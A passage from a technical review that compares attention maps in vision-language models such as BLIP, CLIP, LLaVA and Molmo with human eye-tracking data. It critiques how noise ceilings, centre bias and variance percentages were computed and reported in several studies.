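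Centre bias could account for part of the 70%. The information-gain scores, which correct for this bias, were positive for all three maps: 0.89 bits for BLIP's cross-attention, 0.67 for CLIP and 0.51 for BLIP's vision-only attention. A gain of 0.89 bits means the map gave the places where people looked about 1.9 times as much probability as the baseline did, on geometric average. The positive scores suggest that the match goes beyond centre bias, but they don't show how much of the 70% would remain without it, because Kewenig and colleagues report no human ceiling for information gain.

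### Noise ceilings and the correction for attenuation

A noise ceiling is the highest score any model could reach on data with a given amount of noise. A simple model of gaze shows that agreement among people is not necessarily a noise ceiling.

Suppose that each viewer's heatmap H is the sum of a pattern S that all viewers share and a deviation E that is specific to that viewer and that moment. If the deviations are unrelated to S and to each other, and equally large for everyone, two results follow:

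- The correlation between two viewers is Var(S) / Var(H). This ratio is the reliability of a single heatmap, R.
- The correlation between the shared pattern and one viewer is Var(S) / √(Var(S) × Var(H)), which simplifies to √R.

The second correlation is higher because only one of the two maps contains noise. If 32% of the variance in each heatmap is shared, two viewers correlate at 0.32, but a model that reproduced the shared pattern perfectly would correlate with each of them at √0.32, or about 0.57. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) proves that no model can do better, because the best possible prediction is the reproducible part of the data, which correlates with the data at the square root of the reliability.

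This is a special case of the correction for attenuation, which the psychologist Charles Spearman (1904) introduced in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things*. (The rank correlation in the film study is also named after him.) Noise in either of two measures pulls their correlation towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

Here R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures. In an example from *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), the square root is 0.75, so a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.22. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root gives the true one. Spearman (1910) defended the formula against its critics by arguing that a correlation has little scientific value if it depends as much on how well someone measured two things as on the things themselves.

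In the film study, only the gaze data need this correction, because BLIP produces the same map each time it processes the same frame and text. Conclusions about cross-attention in general would also have to account for differences between trained models, since a second BLIP trained from scratch might produce somewhat different maps. For this reason, *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which compares models with people's ratings of images, trains several copies of each model and includes the agreement among them in the ceiling. The film study has only one copy of BLIP, so its ceiling can't include this agreement.

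If a map is noise-free, the share of explainable variance it explains is r² / R, where r is the map's correlation with a single viewer. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) uses the same formula for predictions about language models. The 70% figure instead uses r² / 0.32², which is correct only if 0.32 is the highest correlation a map could reach.

### Pairs of viewers, or one viewer and the average

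According to its methods section, the film study calculated the ceiling by "correlating each participant's probability distribution with the N-1 (199) other probability distributions" and then averaging. This seems to mean 199 separate correlations for each person, one with every other viewer. A figure caption that calls 0.32 a "mean inter-human correlation" supports this reading.

However, Kewenig and colleagues use almost the same phrase for their ceiling on the relevance ratings, where they compare each person "against the N-1 (199) other participants". They explain elsewhere that they compared each person with the mean of the other 199, so they may have done the same for gaze.

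The choice matters because averaging 199 heatmaps cancels most of the individual deviations and leaves approximately the shared pattern S. One person's correlation with that average is then roughly √R, the noise ceiling. *The “Narratives” fMRI dataset for evaluating models of naturalistic language comprehension*, which applies this leave-one-out method to brain scans of people listening to stories, notes that the method gives higher correlations than comparing people in pairs.

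| | 0.32 is the average over pairs of viewers | 0.32 compares each viewer with the mean of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible correlation with one viewer | 0.57 | about 0.32 |
| Agreement this implies between two viewers | 0.32 | about 0.10 |
| Share explained by BLIP cross-attention | 23% | 71% |
| Share explained by CLIP | 17% | 53% |
| Share explained by BLIP vision-only (ceiling 0.21) | 10% | 46% |

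Kewenig and colleagues do not report the figures for pairs, which are a recalculation. For BLIP's cross-attention, the figure is 0.27² / 0.32 = 0.23. Even on the other reading, 71% is slightly too high, because averaging over 199 people still leaves a little noise. Allowing for that noise gives about 68%.

The recalculation assumes that gaze follows the simple model above and that the formulas, which hold exactly for ordinary correlations, are roughly right for rank correlations. It also treats an average over 1,500 segments as if it were a single correlation. The most doubtful assumption is that the deviations are independent. If webcam tracking pulls everyone's estimated gaze towards the middle of the screen, it raises both the ceiling and the correlation with central maps, so the final percentage could be too high or too low.

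Pairs, and therefore 23%, fit the paper's wording slightly better, but the parallel with the ratings means we can't be confident. The analysis code, which Kewenig and colleagues plan to release on publication, would settle the question.

Researchers often confuse the two kinds of ceiling. *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* (van Bree and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely related mistake with split-half reliability, the correlation between two halves of a dataset. Split-half reliability is the maximum share of variance that a model can explain, but it is easy to misread as the maximum correlation because it is itself a correlation. Misreading it this way sets the ceiling too low and makes models look closer to it than they are. The paper's systematic literature analysis suggests that most studies using split-half ceilings misread them in this way. If the 0.32 comes from pairs,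 the film study made the same mistake.

A leave-one-out ceiling can also be too low for some purposes. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) show in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* that the usual methods underestimate the true ceiling in various settings, and they warn that data from different people rarely fit the assumption of one common signal. For example, some viewers may consistently prefer to look at faces, which the ceiling treats as noise even though a model with information about the viewer could predict it. This is fair to BLIP, which has no such information, but a model that explained 100% of the shared variance would still miss the predictable part of individual gaze.

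Measuring that part would require showing the same person the same clip several times, which is difficult with films because people watch differently once they know what is coming. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* gives the same reason for using agreement between people instead of repeated recordings of one person listening to a story.

### The ratings: 72%, 52% or 18%

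The film study reports a second percentage, for how well models predicted people's ratings of a clip's relevance to the target word. The best model was FLAVA, a vision-language model that can also process text alone. Its estimates for the 100 clips correlated at 0.42 with the average human ratings. Kewenig and colleagues divide this by a ceiling of 0.58 and report the result, 72%, as the share of explainable variance that the model explained.

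But 0.42 / 0.58 is a ratio of correlations, and the share of variance is its square, 52%. The study squares the ratio for gaze but not for ratings, so its 70% for gaze and 72% for ratings are on different scales. Without squaring, the gaze figure would be 84%.

Other studies report the plain ratio as a share of variance. *TRIBE* (2025), a model that predicts brain activity during films, reaches 0.54 of its ceiling, and the paper describes this as 54% of explainable variance, although squaring 0.54 gives 29%. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) avoids the problem by dividing variance by the squared ceiling. The plain ratio is reasonable to report if it isn't called a share of variance. Del Giudice (2021) prefers ratios of correlations for comparing the importance of two effects, because they usually stay closer to the units that researchers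 care about. Squaring makes differences look larger. BLIP's correlation with gaze is 16% higher than CLIP's, but its share of variance is 34% higher.

The ratings figure has a more serious problem, which squaring does not fix. The 0.42 is a correlation with averages over all participants, but the ceiling of 0.58 is for predicting one person. An average of 200 ratings contains far less noise than a single rating, so its ceiling is much higher. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings:

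R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

A leave-one-out correlation of 0.58 implies a reliability of about 0.58² = 0.34 for one person's ratings. For the average of 200 people, the formula gives 0.99. Almost all the variance in the clip averages is therefore explainable, and FLAVA explains 0.42² / 0.99 of it, or about 18%. This recalculation is also not in the preprint, and it assumes that individual deviations in the ratings are independent. The correlation of 0.42 is also uncertain because it comes from only 100 clips. Its standard 95% interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.57, or 6% to 33% of the variance.

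A separate analysis in the same study supports the lower figure. Kewenig and colleagues kept every person's rating of every clip instead of averaging them. They fitted a straight line to 99 clips, used it to predict the ratings of the remaining one, and repeated this for each clip. FLAVA with images reached a cross-validated R² of 0.076, so it explained 7.6% of the variance in ratings it had not been fitted to. GPT-4 with images reached 0.061. The text-only versions all had negative values, which means their predictions were worse than predicting the average rating every time.

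At most about 34% of the variance in single ratings is predictable from the clip, so 7.6% is about 22% of what FLAVA could have explained, close to the 18% from the averages. Kewenig and colleagues defend the small R² by noting that values between 0.05 and 0.10 are common in studies of reading times. That defence is fair, since individual responses are noisy in both cases, but it doesn't support the claim that FLAVA captures 72% of the explainable variance.

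### What a ceiling analysis should report

The raw correlation should come first, with the ceiling next to it. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* plots uncorrected correlations and the ceiling in the same graph, so readers can see whether a high percentage of the ceiling reflects a good model or a low ceiling. For gaze, the main result would then be a correlation of 0.27 against a ceiling of either 0.32 or 0.57.

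Researchers should also state exactly what they correlated with what, ideally as a formula. The ceiling has to be calculated for the same kind of data the model was compared with, either single viewers or averages of the same number of people. This choice can change the ceiling considerably. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a single rating of a street image has an estimated reliability of only 0.138, which gives a maximum correlation of about 0.37, while the averaged ratings reach 0.525, which gives a maximum of about 0.72. Researchers should also say whether any percentage they report is a ratio of correlations or of variances.

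A ceiling is an estimate, so reporting it as one number overstates its precision. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* recommends an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound, which no model could beat, is the score of the pattern that best fits all participants, including the one being predicted. The lower bound is calculated the same way but without that participant. With 200 viewers, the two bounds should be close. Confidence intervals should come from resampling both people and whole clips, since the 15 segments of a clip are not independent. Significance tests are better done on the raw correlations. In *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, Schumacker reports the psychologist Paul Muchinsky's warning that corrected correlations are unsuited to such tests.

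Attention maps need to be compared with a floor as well as a ceiling. The floor is the correlation that a map unrelated to the film would reach, such as a fixed bright spot in the middle of the screen. If such a map reached a correlation of 0.20 in the film study, it would explain 39% of the variance by the study's own formula.

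## Tests with controlled sentences, where the target has not yet been named

The film study could not test anticipation, because participants had read the target word before each clip and the attention maps were averages over all the words of the dialogue. Sentences from visual-world experiments avoid both problems. Researchers can give a model a picture and a sentence that stops before the noun, then change one earlier word, as Altmann and Kamide did with "eat" and "move".

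At least two groups have tested models in this way. One measured attention weights in LLaVA, and the other calculated attribution scores for CLIP.

### What James will wear

The LLaVA test builds on an experiment with people in *Prediction involves two stages* (Corps, Brooke and Pickering, 2022). In its third part, 32 native English speakers in Edinburgh heard sentences such as "James would like to wear the nice tie" or "Kate would like to wear the nice dress" and saw pictures of a tie, a dress, a drill and a hairdryer. The verb narrows the four objects to two, and the name narrows them to one if the listener relies on gender stereotypes. The pictures fitted these stereotypes well, as other people had rated the feminine ones 83 on average and the masculine ones 19, on a scale from 1 (masculine) to 100 (feminine).

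Both cues affected where people looked before the noun, which began about 820 ms after the start of the verb. From 384 ms after the start of the verb, people who heard about James looked at the tie more than the drill. They looked at the tie more than the dress only from 636 ms. Corps and colleagues conclude that prediction has two stages. A word first activates whatever listeners associate with it, so "wear" activates everything wearable. Listeners then work out what this particular person is likely to wear. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which people who heard "Bill will arrest" looked at a policeman as well as a robber, though Bill is unlikely to arrest a policeman.

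The average gap between the two effects was 252 ms. The confidence interval printed for it, 500 to 850 ms, must be a misprint, since it doesn't contain 252 and is identical to the interval for the start of the gender effect. The order of the effects is better supported than the length of the gap. *Evidence for a two-stage account of prediction* (Corps, Brooke and Pickering, 2021), a conference summary of the same experiment, uses a different analysis and gives 300 and 450 ms for the two effects. The verb effect also came first when the sentences began with "You", by 611 ms, and when they began with "I", by a marginally significant 122 ms.

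### LLaVA's attention after each word

In 2024, three researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong adapted these materials for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA 1.5. They used 28 pairs of sentences such as "Tonight, James will wear the nice tie" and "Tonight, Kate will wear the nice dress", each with a display of four objects. They gave the model each sentence up to the name, then up to the verb, then up to the adjective, and finally in full, each time with the same display and the instruction to read carefully and look at the objects.

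After each segment, the researchers took the attention weights from its last word to the four pictures. They kept only the largest weight for each picture in each layer (max-pooling), then divided it by the total for all four pictures. These shares correspond to the shares of looks in a visual-world experiment.

| Sentence so far | Effect of fitting the verb | Effect of fitting the gender |
|---|---|---|
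| Tonight, James | not reported | 0.00 (p = .744) |
| … will wear | 0.01 (p < .001) | 0.00 (p = .852) |
| … the nice | 0.04 (p < .001) | 0.00 (p = .389) |
| … tie | 0.02 (p < .001) | 0.01 (p = .527) |

With no preference, each object would receive 25% of the attention. If the researchers coded their conditions in the usual way, an effect of 0.04 means that each wearable object received about 27% and each of the others about 23%. The shift is small, but it comes before the noun and in the right direction. Conspicuous pictures are unlikely to have caused it, because every object in Corps and colleagues' materials serves once as a target and once as a distractor.

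The Hong Kong researchers also reanalysed the human recordings, treating the time from the start of the verb to the start of the noun as a single period. Over that period, the verb effect was 0.09 and the gender effect 0.03 (p = .040). People and LLaVA differed significantly in the gender effect but not in the verb effect (p = .098). However, the human verb effect was more than twice as large as the model's largest, so the non-significant difference doesn't show that the model uses the verb as strongly as people do.

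The human gender effect is small in this analysis partly because the analysis averages over a period when most of the effect has not yet appeared. The time windows also don't account for the delay between hearing a word and moving the eyes in response. The researchers assigned the first 350 ms after verb onset to the verb, but in the main analysis of the James and Kate sentences, the human verb effect began only at 384 ms. A comparison by segment could therefore show the model responding at the verb and people responding mainly at the adjective, even if both were responding to the same word.

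The last row of the table is a reason to doubt the measure. By then, the sentence has named the tie, which is also the object that fits James, so attention from the word "tie" to the picture of the tie would count as a gender effect. Yet the estimate is indistinguishable from zero (0.01, standard error 0.02). Listeners look at an object when they hear its name, so a stand-in for gaze should reflect at least that. If the pooled weights don't clearly distinguish an object the sentence has just named, their failure to distinguish the one that suits James is weak evidence about whether the model took his gender into account.

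The researchers also tested each layer separately. After the verb, the verb effect was significant in layers 10, 12 and 17. Since LLaVA's language model has 32 layers, one or two would be expected to pass a 5% test by chance, so three is weak evidence for any particular layer. After the adjective, the effect was significant in layers 7 to 26. Chance is unlikely to explain a run of 20 layers, even though neighbouring layers aren't independent. The researchers conclude that the middle layers matter most for this kind of prediction, while Kewenig and colleagues found their best match with gaze in layers 9 and 10 of 12. The Hong Kong researchers suggest that the difference comes from the tasks, but it could just as well come from the models, since BLIP, CLIP and LLaVA combine image and text in different places or not at all.

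When the researchers replaced the clip art with pictures of real objects, a gender effect of 0.01 appeared after the verb (p < .001), as large as the verb effect had been at that point with clip art. They suggest that LLaVA processes realistic pictures better because it was trained mostly on them. One of their preliminary tests supports this. When they had LLaVA rate the clip-art objects from 1 (masculine) to 5 (feminine), the feminine objects averaged 3.13 and the masculine ones 2.67, both close to neutral. People who rated almost the same pictures had placed the two groups far apart. The missing gender effect with clip art may therefore not hold for LLaVA in general, and it may be even less likely to hold for newer models, since LLaVA 1.5 dates from 2023.

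### What LLaVA wrote about James

In another preliminary test, the researchers removed the final noun and asked LLaVA to complete the sentence with one of the objects in the picture. This shows whether the model can use the two cues at all.

| | Fits | Doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Completions by verb | 83.77 | 12.52 |
| Completions by gender | 64.61 | 29.52 |

These figures are apparently percentages. LLaVA chose objects that fitted the gender of the name in the sentence (James or Kate) more than twice as often as objects that didn't (p < .001), even with the clip art for which its attention showed no gender preference.

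Reading the maps as an explanation would have led to the wrong conclusion that the name made no difference to the answer. When LLaVA processes "nice", it can use information from both the picture and the earlier word "James". Suppose it gives the tie and the dress equal weight, so that information about both enters the vector for "nice". Information from "James" can then favour the tie in a later step. The name would decide the answer without changing the weights on the picture, so a map of those weights would not show its effect.

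LLaVA's completions may also depend less on the picture than the task suggests. Given only the text "James will wear the nice", a language model is presumably more likely to continue with "tie" than "dress". Repeating the completion test with a blank image, or with the objects listed in words, would show how much of the gender preference comes from the text.

The mismatch doesn't prove that attention was irrelevant to the answers, because the two tests used different prompts. The prompt for the completions said that the sentence would mention one of the four objects and asked for one or two words, while the prompt for the attention weights asked the model only to read and look. LLaVA may have distributed its attention differently when it had to choose an object, but nobody recorded the weights then.

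Pooling could also have hidden a gender preference. For example, one attention head might give the tie 0.30 and the dress 0.10, while a second gives each of them 0.40. If pooling keeps the largest weight across heads, both objects get 0.40 and the first head's preference is lost, even though that head may determine the answer. A better test would record every head's weights at the step where LLaVA produces its noun, and check whether they differ between trials where it writes "tie" and trials where it writes "dress". Any difference would still be a correlation, and would not show that the weights caused the choice of noun.

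### Dividing CLIP's similarity score among words and patches

Shankar and colleagues used Altmann and Kamide's original pictures. The set contains 18 scenes, two more than the published experiment used. Each scene is paired with two sentences, one with a verb that singles out the target ("eat") and one with a verb that doesn't ("move"). The study's scores are attributions, not attention weights, so it provides no evidence about attention maps. The researchers chose not to examine the attention patterns in CLIP's text encoder because of doubts about what self-attention patterns mean.

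Their attribution method, called Integrated Jacobians, divides CLIP's similarity score among pairs of a word and an image patch in four steps:

1. Choose an uninformative reference input for the sentence and another for the image.
2. Change each reference gradually into the real input. At every step, calculate how much each entry of the encoder's output vector would change if each number in the input changed slightly. A table of these rates is called a Jacobian, and the method averages the tables over all the steps.
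3. Multiply the averaged rates by the difference between the real input and the reference. This gives the amount by which each word has shifted the sentence vector and each patch has shifted the image vector.
4. For every word and patch, multiply the two shifts entry by entry and add up the products. The result is the contribution of that pair to the similarity.

As a formula:

f(s, t) ≈ Σᵢⱼₖ (s − rₛ)ᵢ Jˢᵢₖ Jᵗₖⱼ (t − rₜ)ⱼ

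Here s and t are the two inputs, rₛ and rₜ their references, and Jˢ and Jᵗ the averaged Jacobians. The index k runs over the entries of the output vectors, and i and j run over the numbers in the two inputs. Adding the terms for one word and one patch gives the score for that pair. The sum is approximate because it treats the similarity that CLIP assigns to the references as zero.

In an invented example with two-entry vectors, "eat" shifts the sentence vector by (2, −1). The cake patch shifts the image vector by (3, 0) and the train patch by (0, 2). The score for "eat" and the cake is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 0 = 6, and for "eat" and the train it is 2 × 0 + (−1) × 2 = −2. Together, the two pairs add 4 to the similarity. An attention weight is never negative, so it couldn't show that the pair of "eat" and the train lowers the similarity. Attention weights also describe only one step inside the network,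 while these scores measure the input's effect on the output.

At each word, Shankar and colleagues added up the scores of all the words so far. They processed each complete sentence only once, relying on the text encoder's left-to-right design to keep "cake" out of the scores for earlier words. This design keeps "cake" from affecting the vector for "eat", but possibly not its score. CLIP takes the sentence vector from the end of the text, where it combines all the words, so "cake" could still affect how much "eat" contributes to that vector. Because both sentences in a pair end in "cake", comparing them cancels any effect the word has by itself, but not one that depends on its combination with "eat". Cutting the sentence off before the noun, as the Hong Kong researchers did, would remove this possibility.

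### The cake after "eat", in four CLIP models

Shankar and colleagues set all negative scores to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and summed them within a box around each object. They defined target preference as the target's total minus the average total of the other objects, so it is 1 if all of the score falls within the target's box.

Before the noun ("eat the"), target preference was 0.267 higher with the constraining verb than with the other verb (p < .001). All four CLIP models showed this effect, with values from 0.227 to 0.318. At the noun, the difference fell to 0.033 and was not significant. The verb made significantly more difference before the noun than at it (interaction = −0.235, p = .005), as one would expect from anticipation. In separate analyses of the four models, however, this interaction was significant in only one.

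This result is more surprising than LLaVA's verb effect. LLaVA contains a language model trained largely to predict the next word, so "wear" should lead it to predict something wearable. CLIP learned only to match complete captions with pictures. Shankar and colleagues therefore suggest that anticipatory looks may not require a special mechanism for prediction, in models or perhaps in people.

They compared CLIP with two baselines. One used visual saliency, which can't produce a verb effect because it doesn't use the sentence. The other left out the pictures and compared CLIP's vector for the sentence so far with its vectors for the words "cake", "train" and so on. This text baseline showed a trend in the same direction, but it wasn't significant (p = .081). The size of the trend can't be compared directly with the main result because similarities between texts vary much less. The test statistic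 was 1.78 for the text baseline and at least 2.63 for each CLIP model. This gap is too small to establish that the pictures contribute much beyond providing each object's location.

The main result looks somewhat tidier than it is because Shankar and colleagues left out one of the five models they tested. They excluded it because it gave the target negative attribution as early as the start of the verb. Their measure can't be interpreted for such a model, so the exclusion is defensible. But they made it after seeing the scores, and the excluded model had the same training data as the one with the largest effect. A fair summary is that four of the five models showed the pattern.

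They also tried four ways of treating the scores and preferred the one that worked best.

| Treatment of the scores | Models with a significant verb effect before the noun |
|---|---|
| Negative scores set to zero | 4 of 4 |
| All scores shifted so that the lowest is zero | 3 of 4 |
| Softmax | 2 of 4 |
| None | 0 of 4 |

Picking the best of four methods makes false positives more likely, but every model's p-value stays below .05 even when multiplied by four. The last row is a bigger problem for explaining CLIP's output, because only the untreated scores add up to the similarity that CLIP calculates, and they show no verb effect. After the negative scores are removed, the remaining scores show which objects match the words but no longer account for the output. That is acceptable in a model of gaze, which Shankar and colleagues set out to build.

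Their best model failed on two scenes. After "The woman will bathe", the attribution went to the woman instead of the baby. This is a sensible reading of the unfinished sentence, since "bathe" usually means bathing oneself. In the other scene, the chef's fish received little attribution after "slice" and no more when the sentence named it, so the model apparently didn't recognise the fish.

### Is it the verb or the whole sentence?

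Captions often mention cakes and eating together. A model that had learned only this association would favour the cake after "eat", regardless of who was eating or the rest of the sentence, whereas a prediction made from the whole sentence would depend on how its words combine. Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish these two possibilities, and they rightly add that Altmann and Kamide's human data can't either, because only the verb changed. They regard associations between verbs and objects as a possible basis for prediction rather than an alternative to it. That may be right for "eat" and "cake", but association alone gives the wrong answer for "Bill will arrest".

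Kamide, Altmann and Haywood (2003), in *The time-course of prediction in incremental sentence processing*, separated the two. They showed 64 people in York 24 scenes. One scene was a fairground with a man, a girl, a motorbike, a carousel, a glass of beer and a jar of sweets. Its sentence began with "The man will ride", "The girl will ride", "The man will taste" or "The girl will taste". Both the motorbike and the carousel fit "ride", but a man is more likely to ride the motorbike and a girl the carousel.

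The table shows the share of trials with a look at the motorbike, averaged with the corresponding looks at the other three objects. The first row, for example, includes looks at the carousel after "The girl will ride".

| Sentence so far | During the verb | Between the verb and the noun |
|---|---|---|
| The man will ride | 9% | 10% |
| The girl will ride | 6% | 7% |
| The man will taste | 6% | 3% |
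| The girl will taste | 6% | 3% |

If only the association between riding and motorbikes mattered, the first two rows would be equal. If only the association between men and motorbikes mattered, the first and third rows would be equal, and both would be higher than the others. Adding the two associations doesn't explain the results either, because "man" would then also attract looks to the motorbike after "taste". During the verb, people looked more at the motorbike only when both words were associated with it, which fits a combination of the two words.

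The differences are small, as Kamide and colleagues admit, and one comparison during the verb narrowly missed significance (p = .052). The timing also conflicts with the two-stage account. In York, the effect of the combination came first and a separate effect of the verb followed, while in Edinburgh the verb effect came first. Kamide and colleagues explain their late verb effect by proposing that people who have settled on the motorbike also glance at the carousel to check the alternative. For the comparison with models, the order of the effects matters less than the fact that people combined the two words before they heard the noun.

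The LLaVA test comes close to this design because it varies the name and keeps the verb. But the gender effect with realistic pictures compares attention to the tie and the drill with attention to the dress and the hairdryer. An association between "James" and masculine things would raise attention to the drill as well as the tie, and would produce this effect even if the verb had no influence. To show that LLaVA combined the name with "wear", the researchers would need to find that the name affected attention to the tie and the dress more than attention to the drill and the hairdryer. They report only the overall gender effect for these pictures.

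The York sentences would also be a good test of CLIP. If its scores are only sums of associations, changing "girl" to "man" should raise the motorbike's score by the same amount after "taste" as after "ride". Researchers would have to check this on the raw scores, because setting negative values to zero and rescaling the rest can make it look as if the model combined two separate associations.

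## Gaze comparisons in image viewing, search and reading

Researchers have also compared models with the gaze of people who describe photographs, search them for an object, memorise them or read text. These tasks show whether the resemblance extends beyond word prediction, but they can't show anticipatory looks because nobody is waiting for a spoken word. One of the studies also reports how high a map can score when it takes no account of the picture, which the film-clip study did not report.

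### Describing 200 photographs

In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) used a laboratory eye tracker to record the eye movements of 49 undergraduates as they looked at 200 photographs, each with at least one person in it. Twenty-two of the students described the whole scene, and the other 27 chose a person in the photograph and said what that person was paying attention to.

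The researchers compared the participants' gaze with attention in six models. They trained four small captioning models themselves, pairing two image encoders (a convolutional network and a vision transformer) with two text decoders (a transformer and an LSTM, an older design that also uses attention weights to take information from the image). The other two, Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B, are much larger models trained by other groups. For each photograph, the researchers averaged a model's attention over all the words it wrote.

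They then correlated the map with each participant's gaze heatmap and divided the result by the average correlation between two participants, which was 0.25 for describing the scene and 0.27 for the other task. Christian and colleagues call this average an upper bound, but because it compares pairs of people, a perfect map of the shared pattern could reach a correlation almost twice as high. A score of 89% means the map predicts one person's gaze nearly as well as another person's gaze does.

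| Map | Describing the scene | … without centre bias | Another person's attention | … without centre bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, convolutional encoder | 89% | 54% | 89% | 68% |
| LSTM, vision transformer | 83% | 63% | 81% | 66% |
| Transformer, convolutional encoder | 61% | 48% | 74% | 54% |
| Transformer, vision transformer | 48% | 36% | 57% | 52% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 94% | 89% | 86% | 78% |
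| Qwen3.5 9B | 66% | 32% | 76% | 54% |
| Centre-only map | 94% | −3% | 74% | −2% |
| GBVS (saliency model) | 92% | 21% | 76% | 20% |
| Spectral residual (saliency model) | 77% | 72% | 68% | 60% |
| Edges in the photograph | 80% | 66% | 67% | 53% |
| Outlines of the people | 80% | 72% | 98% | 92% |

### A map made from the other 199 photographs

Christian and colleagues made the centre-only map for each photograph by averaging everyone's gaze on the other 199 photographs. The map contains no information about the photograph it is tested on, yet for describing the scene it scored 94%, as high as Molmo and higher than the other five models.

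This is possible because of centre bias, which photographers reinforce by often putting their subject in the middle. The study uses Spearman's correlation, like the film-clip study, so a map that ranks the middle high and the edges low gets most pixels roughly right, whatever the photograph shows.

Saliency models, which use contrast and similar features to calculate what stands out in an image, can benefit from the same bias. One of them, GBVS, scored 92% for describing the scene, but its maps were almost the same as the centre-only map, with a correlation of 0.93.

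To find out what each map predicted beyond the centre, the researchers used a partial correlation:

r(A, H | C) = [r(A, H) − r(A, C) × r(H, C)] / √[(1 − r(A, C)²)(1 − r(H, C)²)]

Here A is the attention map, H the gaze heatmap and C the centre-only map. For the LSTM with the convolutional encoder, in the description task, r(A, H) was 0.222, r(H, C) was 0.233 and r(A, C) was about 0.55. If attention and gaze had only the centre in common, their expected correlation would be the product of r(H, C) and r(A, C), which is 0.128. Subtracting this from r(A, H) leaves 0.094, and dividing by the square root of (1 − r(A, C)²)(1 − r(H, C)²) gives a partial correlation of about 0.12. Christian and colleagues, who calculated the partial correlation separately for each person and photograph, report 0.109.

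All six models still showed some correlation with gaze after this correction, so centre bias doesn't explain the whole match, but it does distort the ranking. Before the correction, the small LSTM model scored nearly as high as Molmo, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. Afterwards, Molmo was far ahead in the description task, at 89% compared with 54%. Size alone doesn't explain Molmo's lead, because Qwen3.5 is larger and had the lowest corrected score of the six in that task.

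The models did less well against the other simple maps. When participants described the scene, only Molmo predicted their gaze better than the spectral residual, a saliency model that marks where an image departs from the usual statistics of photographs. When participants had to say what someone in the picture was attending to, the outlines of the people predicted gaze better than any model did. Christian and colleagues conclude that their best model captures something that purely image-driven models miss. That fits the second task, but in the first, none of their four trained models reached the spectral residual's corrected score. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the researchers blurred each simple map by the amount that suited it best and left the attention maps unblurred. In a separate analysis, blurring raised the four trained models' uncorrected scores by 3.5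 to 14.4 percentage points.

In medicine, attention maps can also look accurate just because they match the usual location of a disease. According to a Russian news report, *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), researchers in Hyderabad compared four models' attention maps of chest X-rays with the areas radiologists had marked. On typical cases, the maps were no more accurate than templates of where the disease usually appears. The maps from two models, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma, showed that the models were using the individual image, but only when the finding was in an unusual place. A similar test for gaze would use photographs whose main subject is near the edge.

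### Even attention, and one head out of 784

The two models with LSTM decoders matched gaze best of the four trained models, although their attention was spread almost evenly over the image. Christian and colleagues measured this spread by converting entropy into an effective number of patches. Human gaze covered the equivalent of 18 to 26 of the 196 patches, depending on the task. The LSTM models' attention covered about 195, and the transformer decoders' covered 91 to 148.

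An almost even map can score 89% because Spearman's correlation ignores the size of differences. If one patch has a weight of 0.0052 and another 0.0051, the first ranks higher, just as it would with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. A heatmap can also make an almost even map look uneven, since drawing software usually stretches the colours from the lowest value to the highest. The LSTM models ranked the parts of the photograph somewhat as people did, but weighted nearly all of them equally. Christian and colleagues suggest that such diffuse maps may even have an advantage, because they cover the places people look at only while exploring the scene.

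For models with several attention heads, the researchers reported the score of the head that best matched human gaze, out of 32 in their own transformers, 128 in Qwen3.5 and 784 in Molmo. They chose the head on four fifths of the photographs and scored it on the rest, so chance adds very little to these scores, at most 0.003 to a correlation. The film-clip study did not use separate data to choose and score its best layer. But Molmo's 94% is the score of one head selected for its match to human gaze, and it is little evidence about the other 783.

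The two tasks also changed where people looked. The average gaze heatmaps of the two groups correlated at 0.66 for the same photograph. Attention maps changed less than gaze in the LSTM models, where the correlation between tasks was 0.75 to 0.77, and more in the two small transformers, where it was about 0.35. However, the people differed only in their instructions, while each small model was trained further on 3,299 new captions before the second task, so the change in its maps is a difference between two trained versions of the model. Testing whether attention follows a goal requires giving the same model two different instructions.

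### Looking for a stop sign

Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, did this with Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. The gaze data came from two public collections that use the same photographs. In one, ten people searched each scene for an object such as a clock, a bottle or a sink. In the other, ten different people looked at each scene for five seconds to memorize it for a later test, a task Zhang calls free viewing. About half of the 4,887 scenes analyzed contained the object. The others lacked it but showed places where one would expect to find it, such as a kitchen without a sink.

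Each model received the photograph with a prompt either to search for the object or to remember the scene. For the search maps, Zhang took the attention weights from the object's name to the image and subtracted the weights from the rest of the prompt. Zhang set negative results to zero, so the map shows only where the name's weights were higher. Zhang then averaged across heads, giving more weight to those with concentrated attention. Zhang also removed two corners of the image that had high weights whatever the photograph showed. Positions like these, which receive much attention but carry little relevant content, are called attention sinks. For the free-viewing maps, Zhang applied the same processing to the weights from the word "remember" in the other prompt.

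| Model and scene | Search map with search gaze | Search map with free-viewing gaze | Free-viewing map with free-viewing gaze | Free-viewing map with search gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, object present | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Gemma, object present | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Qwen, object absent | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Gemma, object absent | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

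In every row, each map fits the gaze of people doing the same task better than the gaze of people doing the other task. The picture is the same in both tasks, as in Altmann and Kamide's comparison of "eat" and "move", so an object that attracts the eye equally in both can't produce this pattern.

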